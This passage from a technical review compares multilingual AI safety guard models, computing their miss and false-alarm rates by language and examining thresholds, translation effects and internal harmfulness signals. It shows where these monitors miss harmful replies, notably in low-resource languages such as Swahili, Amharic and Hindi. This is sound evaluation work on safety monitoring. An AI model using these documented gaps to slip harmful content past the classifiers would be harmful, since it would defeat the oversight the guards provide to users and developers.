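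Averages over ten languages again hide large differences. When everything was in the local language, the models' error rate was 24% in Swahili and 32% in Zulu, but 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on a test with equal numbers of compliant and violating conversations. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 examples, so its margin of error could be up to 16 percentage points either way.

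There are so few Nyanja examples because most of the translations were filtered out for quality. Abdullahi and colleagues translated everything with Google Translate, scored the translations automatically and kept an example only if the policy and the conversation both scored above 70%. All 435 Swahili test examples passed, compared with 98 of 388 for Igbo. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 examples each to set the cutoff, but nobody checked the other six languages in this way.

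The filter probably removed many examples whose labels had become wrong. It also left Igbo with the quarter of its examples that a machine could translate best, and these may also be easier for guards to label. Guards could therefore make more errors on real Igbo conversations than on the test.

### Checks on replies that models really produced

All the tests above use translated responses. *Layer-wise Swapping* (January 2026) provides a small check on actual model responses, with 50 in each language. It reports how often two guards, Qwen Guard and Gemma Guard, gave the same label as human annotators.

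| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

For a proportion p measured on n responses, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the margin of error is about 0.13, so Qwen Guard's true rate of agreement in Swahili could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The 6-point difference between the two guards in Swahili could easily be chance. The drops from Korean to Swahili, 30 points for Qwen Guard and 24 for Gemma Guard, are too large to attribute to chance. The perfect score in Korean is also uncertain, because a guard that agreed with people 94% of the time would still match all 50 labels about once in 20 tries.

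The annotators read Korean translations of the responses, so a disagreement over a Swahili response could come from the guard or from the translation. Translation can also make a clumsy or ambiguous reply clearer than the original that the guard read. The percentages don't separate missed harm from false alarms. If 35 of the 50 Swahili responses were safe, a guard that called everything safe would also reach 70%.

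Real replies can also be incoherent, which makes it hard to tell a safe answer from a useless one, as *AfriGuard* (October 2026) illustrates. Suppose a user asks in Igbo how to make a poison, and the model starts to comply but produces repeated phrases and half-finished sentences that nobody could follow. One annotator might call the reply safe because it can't hurt anyone, while another might call it harmful because the model began to comply instead of refusing.

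The choice can greatly change a guard's score. If 20 of 100 replies are of this kind and the guard labels them all safe, its accuracy will be 20 points higher under the first annotator's rule than under the second's. Models probably produce more incoherent text in languages they handle less well, so the effect would be largest in the languages where guards seem weakest. A model that writes nonsense in Igbo could also look safer than one that writes fluent Igbo and sometimes produces dangerous content.

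Using a general chat model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4o had one of the highest AUPRC scores on the Southeast Asian responses, but in *ASAS*, an Arabic safety test, its recall as a judge was only about 22%.

### Languages and guards without response scores

SEA-SafeguardBench scores X-Guard, Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service and LakeraGuard on requests but not on responses. The benchmark leaves out Lao and Khmer. Tasawong and colleagues say they couldn't find annotators for the missing countries who met their requirements.

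SEA-SafeguardBench and *UbuntuGuard* don't include WildGuard, so they provide no evidence on how it handles responses in Burmese, Tamil, Swahili or Igbo. *UbuntuGuard* also has no scores for ShieldGemma or Llama Guard 4. *IndicGuard* compares its guard with NVIDIA's but not with Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, so developers can't use it to choose between those two for Bengali or Marathi.

Some widely spoken languages are also missing. *IndicGuard* doesn't cover Odia or Sinhala, and *UbuntuGuard* doesn't cover Amharic, Somali or Oromo. Abdullahi and colleagues tried to include Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, but dropped it because the translations were too poor to test how well a guard handles the language. The translated conversations had an average quality score of 0.38 out of 100, and the policies scored zero.

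## Missed harm and false alarms

A guard's F1 can be lower in Hindi than in English because the guard misses more harmful responses, flags more harmless ones, or does both. The cause varies by guard. On PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma miss many harmful responses and almost never flag harmless ones. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 makes both errors more often in Thai and Hindi than in English.

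### Guards that mostly miss harm

Most published results on PolyGuardPrompts give only F1. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, adds precision and recall for responses. If p is the share of responses that are harmful, those two figures give the FPR:

FPR = recall × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 57.5%. When the share of harmful responses, p, is 16.6%, its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.575 × 0.199 × 0.040, or about 0.5%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other models, along with the counts these rates imply for an average language, with 284 harmful and 1,425 safe responses.

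| Model | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.2% | 32.0% | 0.3% | 193 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.2% | 57.5% | 0.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 88.3% | 71.3% | 1.9% | 81 | 27 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 76.4% | 84.9% | 5.2% | 43 | 74 |
| SingGuard-8B | 79.2% | 87.6% | 4.6% | 35 | 65 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 73.4% | 91.2% | 6.6% | 25 | 94 |
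| GPT-5.1 (a chat model) | 61.7% | 78.8% | 9.7% | 60 | 139 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (a chat model) | 48.4% | 81.1% | 17.2% | 54 | 246 |

The accuracy figures in the same paper imply that 17.7% of the responses were harmful, not 16.6%. Using 17.7% would raise every FPR in the table by a relative 8% or so, but the first two would still round to 0.3% and 0.5%.

All these figures pool the 17 languages, including English, so they don't show whether missed harm or false alarms increase outside English. On the same test, the Qwen Team reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 of 69.7 in English and 65.6 on average in the other 16 languages. If recall were the same in every language and false alarms caused the whole drop, the FPR outside English would have to be about 2.5%, or more than 550 false alarms. The precision that Bai and colleagues report allows for only about 110 across all 17 languages. If the FPR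 instead stays near 0.5% everywhere, recall falls from about 55% in English to 50% in the other languages. The same calculation for ShieldGemma-9B gives a recall of 35% in English and 31% in the other languages.

This argument assumes that the guards raised about as few false alarms in the Qwen Team's test. That is likely for ShieldGemma-9B, whose average F1 is nearly the same in both papers, but less certain for Llama Guard 3, which averages 72.0 in one and 65.8 in the other. Other tests also support the argument. On the Southeast Asian responses, Llama Guard 3's recall was far lower in Burmese than in English, while its FPR was the same. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4, recall and FPR were both lower outside English.

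Errors on *BABELSAFE* are also mostly misses. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 5% for Llama Guard 3, 9% for NVIDIA's multilingual guard and 3% for Qwen3Guard-8B, all with a false positive rate that rounds to zero. These figures also include English, and many of the misses probably reflect regional rules that the three guards were never given. But gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the relevant rule, still caught only 44% of the harmful responses.

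Two guards on that test failed to separate harmful responses from safe ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13% of the safe responses but only 3% of the harmful ones, so a lower threshold would probably add more false alarms than correct flags. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged about 45% of both, which is no better than chance.

The heavy over-flagging suggested by *SingGuard*'s results for WildGuard (41% precision and a calculated FPR of 18%) is probably an artifact. The same paper gives WildGuard an F1 of 51.9 on the English responses in a test built by WildGuard's developers, who measured 75.4. Bai and colleagues ran every guard through one interface that looks for a single safe or unsafe verdict, but WildGuard writes three verdicts at once. If the interface handled this output incorrectly, WildGuard's scores would be lower in every language.

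### A guard that makes both errors more often

Lenin and colleagues give both error rates by language group for the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, again for responses on PolyGuardPrompts:

| Languages | FPR | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7 |
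| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

Both errors roughly double from English to Thai. In Hindi, the FPR is nearly three times the English rate and the miss rate nearly five times. With 284 harmful and 1,425 safe responses in each language, the rates for English and Hindi correspond to these counts:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 271 | 221 |
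| Harmful responses missed | 13 | 63 |
| Safe responses flagged | 67 | 182 |
| Precision | 271 / 338 = 80% | 221 / 403 = 55% |
| F1 | 87.1 | 64.3 |

The F1 scores are within 0.1 of the published ones, so the counts are about right. In Hindi, nearly half of the responses the guard flags are harmless.

An FPR of 12.8% produces almost three times as many errors as a miss rate of 22.2% because the test has five safe responses for every harmful one. The false alarms also lower F1 more than the misses do. F1 would be about 77 if the guard had its English FPR and its Hindi miss rate, but about 74 if it had its Hindi FPR and its English miss rate.

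Everyday traffic contains a much larger share of harmless responses, so precision would be lower in both languages. With fifty safe responses for each harmful one, about 29% of the guard's flags would be correct in English and 11% in Hindi. People reviewing every flagged response would read about nine in Hindi to find a harmful one, compared with three or four in English.

When both error rates rise, the guard's scores for harmful and safe responses overlap more, and changing the threshold can lower one rate only by raising the other. If the scores follow two bell curves, as assumed earlier, the curves' centers are about 3.4 apart in English and 1.9 apart in Hindi. To lower the Hindi miss rate to the English rate of 4.6%, the guard would have to flag about 41% of safe Hindi responses.

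These rates overstate HaloGuard's accuracy because it received extra training on mistakes from this test. Before that training, it missed an average of 31.7% of harmful responses and flagged 8.3% of safe ones. Afterward, it missed 7.5% and flagged 6.1%, which brought the two error rates much closer together. A guard's tendency to miss harm or to over-flag may therefore depend as much on its latest round of training as on the language of the responses.

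A high false positive rate outside English isn't necessarily caused by the language. SEA-Guard-12B flags about a quarter of safe responses in both Southeast Asian languages and English.

### One threshold for every language

Developers often choose one threshold and apply it to every language. Qwen3Guard's loose and strict modes show roughly what happens when the threshold moves. Switching the 8-billion-parameter guard from loose to strict mode cuts its misses in an average language from 81 to 43 and raises its false alarms from 27 to 74, while its F1 hardly changes (78.9 and 80.4). The distance between the two bell curves is about 2.6 in both modes, as we would expect if the guard separates harmful from harmless responses equally well in each and only the threshold moves.

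For Llama Guard 3 the distance is about 2.8, so many of its misses on this test may come from a threshold that is too high. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 would have a recall of about 88% at the FPR of Qwen3Guard's strict mode. That estimate is rough because it is based on only about 110 false alarms and pools all the languages. But the guard's best threshold on the Southeast Asian responses, around 0.1, also suggests that its threshold is too high.

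Using one threshold for every language can cause errors when a guard's scores run higher in some languages than in others. Suppose a typical harmful response scores 0.8 in English and a typical safe one 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 works well. If the same responses score 0.4 and 0.1 in a second language, the guard would miss the harmful one, and if they score 0.9 and 0.6 in a third, it would flag the safe one. The guard scores the harmful response above the safe one in all three languages, so a threshold of 0.25 in the second and 0.75 in the third would fix both errors.

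Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found differences of this kind in a toxicity classifier. They tested the classifier and several guards on short hateful and harmless statements in 11 languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs or swear words, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech on the surface, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to object to it. The guards judged each statement as a user's request, so their results don't measure response classification.

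The classifier's typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French but only 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of the harmless ones in French and 58% in Portuguese. Across the 11 languages, those with more false alarms tended to have fewer misses (correlation −0.73). Setting a separate threshold for each language would make the errors more even, but it wouldn't make the classifier accurate, because it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

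The two larger guards in the study did not follow this pattern. The table gives the share of harmless statements that each guard flagged, then the share of hateful statements that it missed:

| Language (requests) | Qwen3Guard-8B: flagged / missed | PolyGuard-Qwen: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| French | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Portuguese | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
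| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

In Arabic and Hindi, Qwen3Guard misses much more harmful content, while its false alarms stay about the same or fall. PolyGuard-Qwen raises more false alarms in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more harmful content there than in any language except Hindi. In both languages, the two guards are little better than chance at scoring hateful statements higher than harmless ones, so changing the score threshold for labeling a response harmful would not help much.

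These results may not hold for responses. PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 on responses in PolyGuardPrompts is almost the same in Arabic as in English. That test also covers much more than hate speech and contains few statements designed to look like hate.

### What it takes to set thresholds by language

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured the effect of applying a confidence threshold set in English to other languages. They tested 25 models that pick one of several options and output a confidence level, on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to content safety. An application can accept answers above the threshold and send the rest to a person. When a threshold made 95% of accepted answers correct in English, the same threshold made 90.6% correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong about doubled.

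On the safety tasks, accuracy dropped by an average of 4.3 points outside English, while confidence dropped by only 1.3 points. These figures cover several kinds of task and don't measure how often guards miss harmful responses, but a guard with the same weakness would assign too much confidence to its wrong verdicts.

New thresholds recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 200 labeled examples per language, 94.7% of accepted answers were correct, but the models could accept fewer answers. To reach 95% in Tamil, they had to pass 40% of cases to a person, compared with 15% in English. As with HaloGuard in Hindi, the models' scores separated right from wrong answers less well in Tamil, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

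*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 100 to 200 labels per language for ordinary text classification, such as sorting African news stories by topic. The labels have to come from the text the system will see. When the researchers set thresholds on one official part of a sentiment dataset and tested them on another, a method designed to be reliable 90% of the time was reliable only 80% of the time in Moroccan Arabic.

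Estimating a guard's recall takes a lot of labeling because it requires harmful responses, which are rare. If one reply in 51 is harmful, a developer would have to label about 5,100 ordinary replies in a language to find 100 harmful ones. Setting a threshold for a tolerable false positive rate takes much less labeling, since almost any sample of traffic contains plenty of safe replies. A developer who only did this for Swahili, for example, would know how many harmless replies the guard blocks but not how many harmful ones it misses.

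### Why some studies find too many flags and others too few

Studies have claimed both that guards over-flag non-English text and that they under-flag it. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, found both problems when it tested four guards on requests in English and other languages. One of the guards, Aegis-Defensive, a further-trained version of the original Llama Guard, had a high false positive rate in the lower-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili.

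On XSafety, the same guard scored higher outside English (an F1 of 73.1) than in English (67.6). Every request in XSafety counts as harmful, so a guard can't raise a false alarm there, and flagging more can only help. Precision is then always 100%, and recall follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

with F1 on a scale of 0 to 1. Aegis-Defensive's recall rose from about 51% in English to 58% in the other languages. For MD-Judge, a guard built on a different base model, it fell from about 41% to 17%. Two guards on the same requests therefore changed in opposite directions, and a study of either one alone would have reached the opposite conclusion about guards in general.

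Some tests can reveal only false alarms. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a guard for Polish, reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16–17% of real Polish requests. People labeled only the texts that at least one guard had flagged, so they never saw any harmful requests that every guard had missed, and the paper does not report recall.

Differences in the guard, the task and the make-up of the test explain much of the disagreement. For responses, the evidence for under-flagging comes mainly from Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. HaloGuard shows that missed harm and false alarms can increase together, at least in Hindi and Thai. The clearest evidence for over-flagging concerns requests, and it doesn't show that the same guards flag more harmless responses.

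### What a report must publish

For each language, a reader needs the guard's recall and false positive rate on responses, and the number of harmful and safe responses used to calculate them, because different errors can produce the same F1. For example, WildGuard's response F1 of 44.4 in Arabic on PolyGuardPrompts could mean that it caught 29% of the harmful responses and flagged almost no safe ones, or that it caught every harmful response and flagged half of the safe ones.

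When most of the responses are harmful, a guard can have high precision and still have a high FPR. In Bai and colleagues' results for RTP-LX, the collection of toxic text, about 95% of the responses count as harmful. Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 96.9% there, but the formula gives an FPR of about 38%. IBM's Granite Guardian has the best F1, 97.3, but a guard that flagged every response would get the same score, and Granite Guardian's calculated FPR is roughly 100%.

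Recall can mislead too if a paper averages it over both classes. Bramhecha and colleagues list accuracy and recall for models that they trained separately for each Indic language, and the two figures are identical in every row. This is what happens when recall is an average over harmful and safe responses, weighted by how common each is:

weighted recall = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) = accuracy

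One Tamil guard model labels 82.7% of responses correctly. If half of the responses are harmful, it could be catching 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging about 5% of the harmless ones, or catching 95% and wrongly flagging about 30%.

Reports should also state the threshold and give AUPRC for each language, to show whether the guard ranks responses well enough for a new threshold to help or whether it needs better training. Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the guard's ranking with how well native speakers tell harmful responses from harmless ones in the same cases, which also shows how hard the test is in each language.

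Small tests produce large gaps between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each language has 100 cases, its best and worst languages will differ by about 9 points on average. A test needs about 200 cases per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Only safe responses count toward these totals for the FPR, and only harmful ones for the miss rate. PolyGuardPrompts has enough safe responses per language to detect a 5-point rise in the FPR, but its 284 harmful ones are enough only for larger rises in the miss rate. HaloGuard's miss rate is 17.6 points higher in Hindi than in English, well above the smallest rise the test can detect, but the 2.8-point difference between Arabic and English could be chance.

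## Why guards misjudge responses in other languages

A guard might miss more harmful responses in Hindi than in English for several reasons. It might base its verdict almost entirely on the request, or it might fail to recognize refusals in Hindi. Its underlying language model might be weak in Hindi, or its safety training might not carry over from English. These problems need different fixes, but few experiments separate them, and most of those tested requests rather than responses.

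### Judging the request instead of the reply

Lenin and colleagues tested for this fault in English while developing HaloGuard 2.0. They used 332 requests, each with two generated replies. One reply turns harmful partway through, while the other covers the same topic and stays safe. A guard that looks only at the request has to give both replies the same verdict. These are the results for the guard after its first stage of training, with what a rise in each outcome might mean if someone repeated the test in another language:

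| Replies flagged | Pairs (English) | What a rise in another language would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 46 (13.9%) | The guard reads replies better than in English |
| Both | 152 (45.8%) | It relies more on the request |
| Neither | 134 (40.4%) | It overlooks the harm, or its scores fall below the threshold |
| Only the safe one | 0 | It is guessing, or translation has spoiled the labels |

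The guard flagged 59.6% of the harmful replies and 45.8% of the safe ones. It never flagged only the safe reply in a pair. If its two labels in each pair had been independent, it would have done so in about 0.458 × 0.404 = 18.5% of pairs, or 61 of them.

Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard based its verdicts on the request, but this is slightly too strong. A guard that ignored the replies would have got no pairs right. This one got 46 right, which suggests that the reply affected the score, but usually not enough to change the verdict. The timing of the flags also suggests that the guard relied mainly on the request. HaloGuard updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and its first flag on a harmful reply typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

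The likely cause is the training data. In the first stage of training, 97.8% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely needed later tokens to label a reply. For the second stage, Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 replies, with safe and harmful versions for the same requests. About half of the harmful replies begin harmlessly. They trained a copy of the guard on this data and averaged it with the original.

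On six English response tests, the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The pooled FPR fell from 23.0% to 14.3% and the miss rate from 30.2% to 19.5%. On the WildGuardMix test set, the FPR fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the miss rate rose only slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. We would expect this pattern if the guard had stopped flagging safe replies to harmful requests. But as with the multilingual version, part of the improvement probably comes from training on mistakes from the same tests. Lenin and colleagues don't report a pair score for the finished guard.

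A high pair score can also be misleading. In an earlier attempt, the safe and harmful replies came from different language models. The guard got 88% of pairs right, but its average F1 on the six tests rose by only 0.16 points. It had probably learned, in part, to tell the two models' writing styles apart.

To show that this fault explains errors in Hindi, researchers would have to translate the same pairs into Hindi, have Hindi speakers confirm that the harmful reply in each pair is still harmful and the safe one still safe, and then run the guard on them. Mixing the languages within a conversation would also help. If the guard did well on English replies to Hindi requests but badly on Hindi replies to English requests, the main problem would be how it processes the reply.

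Without such a test, the false-positive rate offers a rough check. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful and p the share of responses that are harmful, and assume that every harmful response follows a harmful request. A guard that judged only the request would then have

FPR ≈ recall × (q − p) / (1 − p)

With q at about 45% and p at 16.6%, as assumed earlier for PolyGuardPrompts, a guard that judged the request and had Llama Guard 3's recall of 57.5% would flag about 20% of safe responses. Llama Guard 3's actual false positive rate is much lower, at about 0.5% based on the precision given in *SingGuard*, or about 3.5% assuming the same recall and the lower F1 of 65.7 that Kumar and colleagues report. For the multilingual HaloGuard before its second stage, the formula gives 23%, but the measured rate was 8.3%. So judging the request is unlikely to be the main reason for these two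 guards' errors on PolyGuardPrompts. It could still explain PolyGuard's and SEA-Guard's many false alarms on the Southeast Asian responses.

### Recognizing refusals and ambiguous words

A guard that can't recognize a refusal in Thai might flag the refusal as harmful because the request was harmful. Partial compliance is harder to judge because a harmful reply can begin by declining and then give dangerous instructions, so the guard has to interpret more than the opening sentence.

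PolyGuard labels refusals as well as harm. Kumar and colleagues give these F1 scores on PolyGuardPrompts, pooled over its 17 languages:

| Base model of the guard | Harmful requests | Refusals | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 87.1 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 86.0 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 83.8 | 81.4 | 66.8 |

All three versions have F1 scores at least 9 points higher for detecting refusals than for detecting harmful responses, perhaps partly because refusals are more common in the test, which tends to raise F1. The smallest version scores only 2 or 3 points below the others on refusals but about 7 points below them on harmful responses, so failing to recognize refusals is probably not its main weakness.

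The pooled scores could still miss a problem in Hindi or Thai. This would be easy to check because PolyGuardPrompts has refusal labels in every language, so a tester could count how often a guard flags refusals and how often it flags other safe replies in each one. If most of HaloGuard's extra false alarms in Hindi were refusals, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

*AfriGuard* (2026) describes a dedicated refusal detector with an F1 above 90 on both English and African-language data. An existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The older detector didn't cover African languages, but it also accepted only short inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to language. The new detector was also trained on data from the same project, which probably helped it.

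General chat models also misclassify refusals. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether replies in 23 languages were refusals. Human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the 600 judgments they checked, and the model misclassified answers as refusals more often than the reverse. A guard with the same tendency could misclassify a harmful reply as a refusal and let it through.

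There is less evidence on vocabulary. Lenin and colleagues found that their English guard wrongly flagged innocent uses of words, such as "coke" for the drink or "shoot" for taking photographs. Other languages have their own ambiguous words, which a guard can't learn from English examples. Translated tests are a poor way to find these errors because their tricky cases were chosen for being ambiguous in English.

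### How well the base model understands the language

The three PolyGuard versions had the same training data, so most of the difference between them should come from their base models. The two larger versions score within 0.4 points of each other on responses, so the choice between good base models of similar size seems to matter little on average over these 17 languages. The much smaller Qwen version scores 7.3 points lower on responses and 3.4 points lower on requests than the larger Qwen version. Smaller models may understand other languages less well, but they may also be worse at judging long replies in any language, and the pooled scores can't separate these two effects.

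Two groups of researchers looked inside language models instead and reached different conclusions. Both studied chat models reading requests, not guards reading responses.

Aziz and colleagues started from the fact that chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages. Across three models, the refusal rate was 87.9% in ten widely used languages and 43.9% in six others: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Either the models don't recognize the harm in those languages, or they recognize it but don't refuse.

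To find out, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' activations, which are the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. If μ<sub>H</sub> is the average activation for harmful requests and μ<sub>N</sub> the average for harmless ones, the direction from one to the other is

v = (μ<sub>H</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>H</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>‖

A request x with activation h(x) gets a harmfulness score, s(x) = h(x) · v. They computed v from the ten widely used languages and tested it in the others. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

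The harmfulness signal had an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model seldom refused, but harmful requests in the six lower-resource languages scored lower overall. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to adjust a threshold, then strengthened or removed the signal accordingly. This raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. They conclude that a total lack of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

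Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in that study were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. Their easy test used ordinary instructions as the harmless requests, while their hard test used harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous. Request length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy test and 0.53 in the hard one.

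These are some results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is an estimate that again assumes two bell curves of equal width. In that case, AUROC equals the share of a standard bell curve below d/√2, where d is the distance between the two curves.

| Language | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, hard test | Estimated recall at an FPR of 5%, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 99% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 97% |
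| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 67% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 31% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 30% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 8% |

A second chat model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern. So in Swahili, a new threshold would work well for clear-cut requests but not for harmless ones that sound dangerous. The earlier paper *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also found that harmful and harmless requests are often less well separated outside English.

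Bad translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the requests back into English and comparing them with the originals. The match was nearly the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but from the easy test to the hard one, AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

Comparing the original English with a back-translation may miss the errors that matter most in XSTest. If a translator uses a Telugu verb that only means killing a living thing for "kill a Python process", the request sounds violent in Telugu. Translating it back restores the word "kill", so the two English versions match closely despite the error. Native speakers would have to read the translations to rule out such errors.

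Part of the weakness may come from how models split text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 8.2 tokens in Telugu for every English word, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. Balani and Panda found that token count accounts for roughly half of the link between a language's resources and its drop in AUROC. But Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic and its AUROC drops far less, and nine languages are too few to confirm the explanation.

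The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Information about harm seems to survive in lower-resource languages, but it is too weak to separate difficult cases. If guards are similar, a developer could fix some of their misses in Swahili by lowering the threshold, but would need a better model to fix the rest. Guards may differ, though, because safety training might strengthen their internal signal and because a guard also receives the reply as input. The experiment would have to be repeated on guards to establish whether the AUROC figures apply to them.

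### How far safety training carries over

A guard model may not apply what it learned from English safety examples to Thai, even if its base model reads Thai well. *MrGuard* (2025) gives an example of an English-trained guard reaching different verdicts on the same request in English and Chinese, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) report the broadest test of transfer across languages. Their guard is a small classifier built on XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They grouped these languages into eight clusters by how similar XLM-R's internal representations of them were. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and trained the guard on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data, machine-translated into those languages.

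The larger version averages an F1 of 86.3 in English. In 11 lower-resource languages that were not in its safety training, including Hausa, Sinhala, Pashto and Javanese, it scores between 82.6 and 86.3 and averages 84.8. These scores cover six machine-translated tests and don't separate requests from responses.

The small gap is less impressive than it looks because several of the tests contain few or no harmless texts, so a guard can score higher on them by flagging more of everything. JBB-Behaviors is an exception, since as published it has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. On that test, CREST scores 78.1 in English and averages 73.7 in the 11 languages. Its score in Thai is 68.6, barely above the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging every request. On RedTeam2K, a collection of harmful requests, CREST scores higher in Thai (88.4) than in English (82.8). It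 may therefore be flagging more text in Thai, whether or not the text is harmful.

Bansal and Mishra also compared transfer from another language with direct training. In Assamese, a guard trained only on Hindi data had an F1 of 83.9, and one trained on Assamese data had an F1 of 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored 86.1 and the Sindhi-trained guard scored 85.6. So training data in the target language may add little when data in a closely related language is available.

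Training a guard on a less closely related language helps somewhat less. On six Indic languages, the Hindi-trained guard averaged 86.3 and a Chinese-trained one averaged 82.7. Training on both raised the score to 87.6. This fits the earlier finding from NVIDIA's guard that adding languages helps at first and then stops helping.

These results suggest that a guard doesn't need safety training in every language, provided its base model is proficient in the language. They don't show that safety training in English alone is enough, and machine-translated tests provide little evidence of how guards handle slang or local forms of harm.

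Improving the quality of translated training data does not seem to make guards consistently more accurate. When Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from PolyGuard's training data, the Ministral version improved on most tests, but the Qwen version got worse.

### Translating into English first

Translation can help to diagnose a guard as well as improve it. A tester runs one guard on English responses, on their Hindi versions, and on the Hindi versions translated back into English. The gap then splits in two:

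English − Hindi = (English − translated) + (translated − Hindi)

Suppose that a guard's recall is 90% in English, 70% in Hindi and 86% on the Hindi responses translated into English. Translation recovers 16 of the 20 points, so most of the gap came from the guard's difficulty with Hindi text. The remaining 4 points could come from translation errors.

If a guard labels Hindi responses more accurately after they are translated into English, that doesn't tell us why it had trouble with Hindi. The base model understands English well, and most safety training is in English, so either could explain the improvement. Tests like PolyGuardPrompts also overstate how much translation helps, because their Hindi texts were themselves translated from English. Translating them back largely restores the original, which wouldn't happen with a response that a model wrote in Hindi.

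Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on IndicSafe, a set of texts with safety labels that reflect local norms, in the original Indic languages and in English translation. Translation raised the F1 of the smaller version from 80.5 to 83.7 and that of the larger one from 81.8 to 84.9, though these scores don't separate requests from responses. The gain is modest, but CREST already handles many languages, and a guard trained only on English might gain more.

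Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard that detects the language of a text, always translates it into English with a version of the translation model mBART-50, and passes the result to a 3-billion-parameter classifier. They tested it on 500 responses that a panel of language models had labeled and that Google's system had translated into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% over all 132 languages.

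They also compared it with Llama Guard 3, which reads the text directly, in the languages that Llama Guard 3 supports:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% | +4.8 |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% | +12.2 |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% | +3.8 |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% | +1.4 |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% | +6.0 |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% | −7.3 |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% | −9.8 |
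| French | 70.4% | 87.2% | −16.8 |

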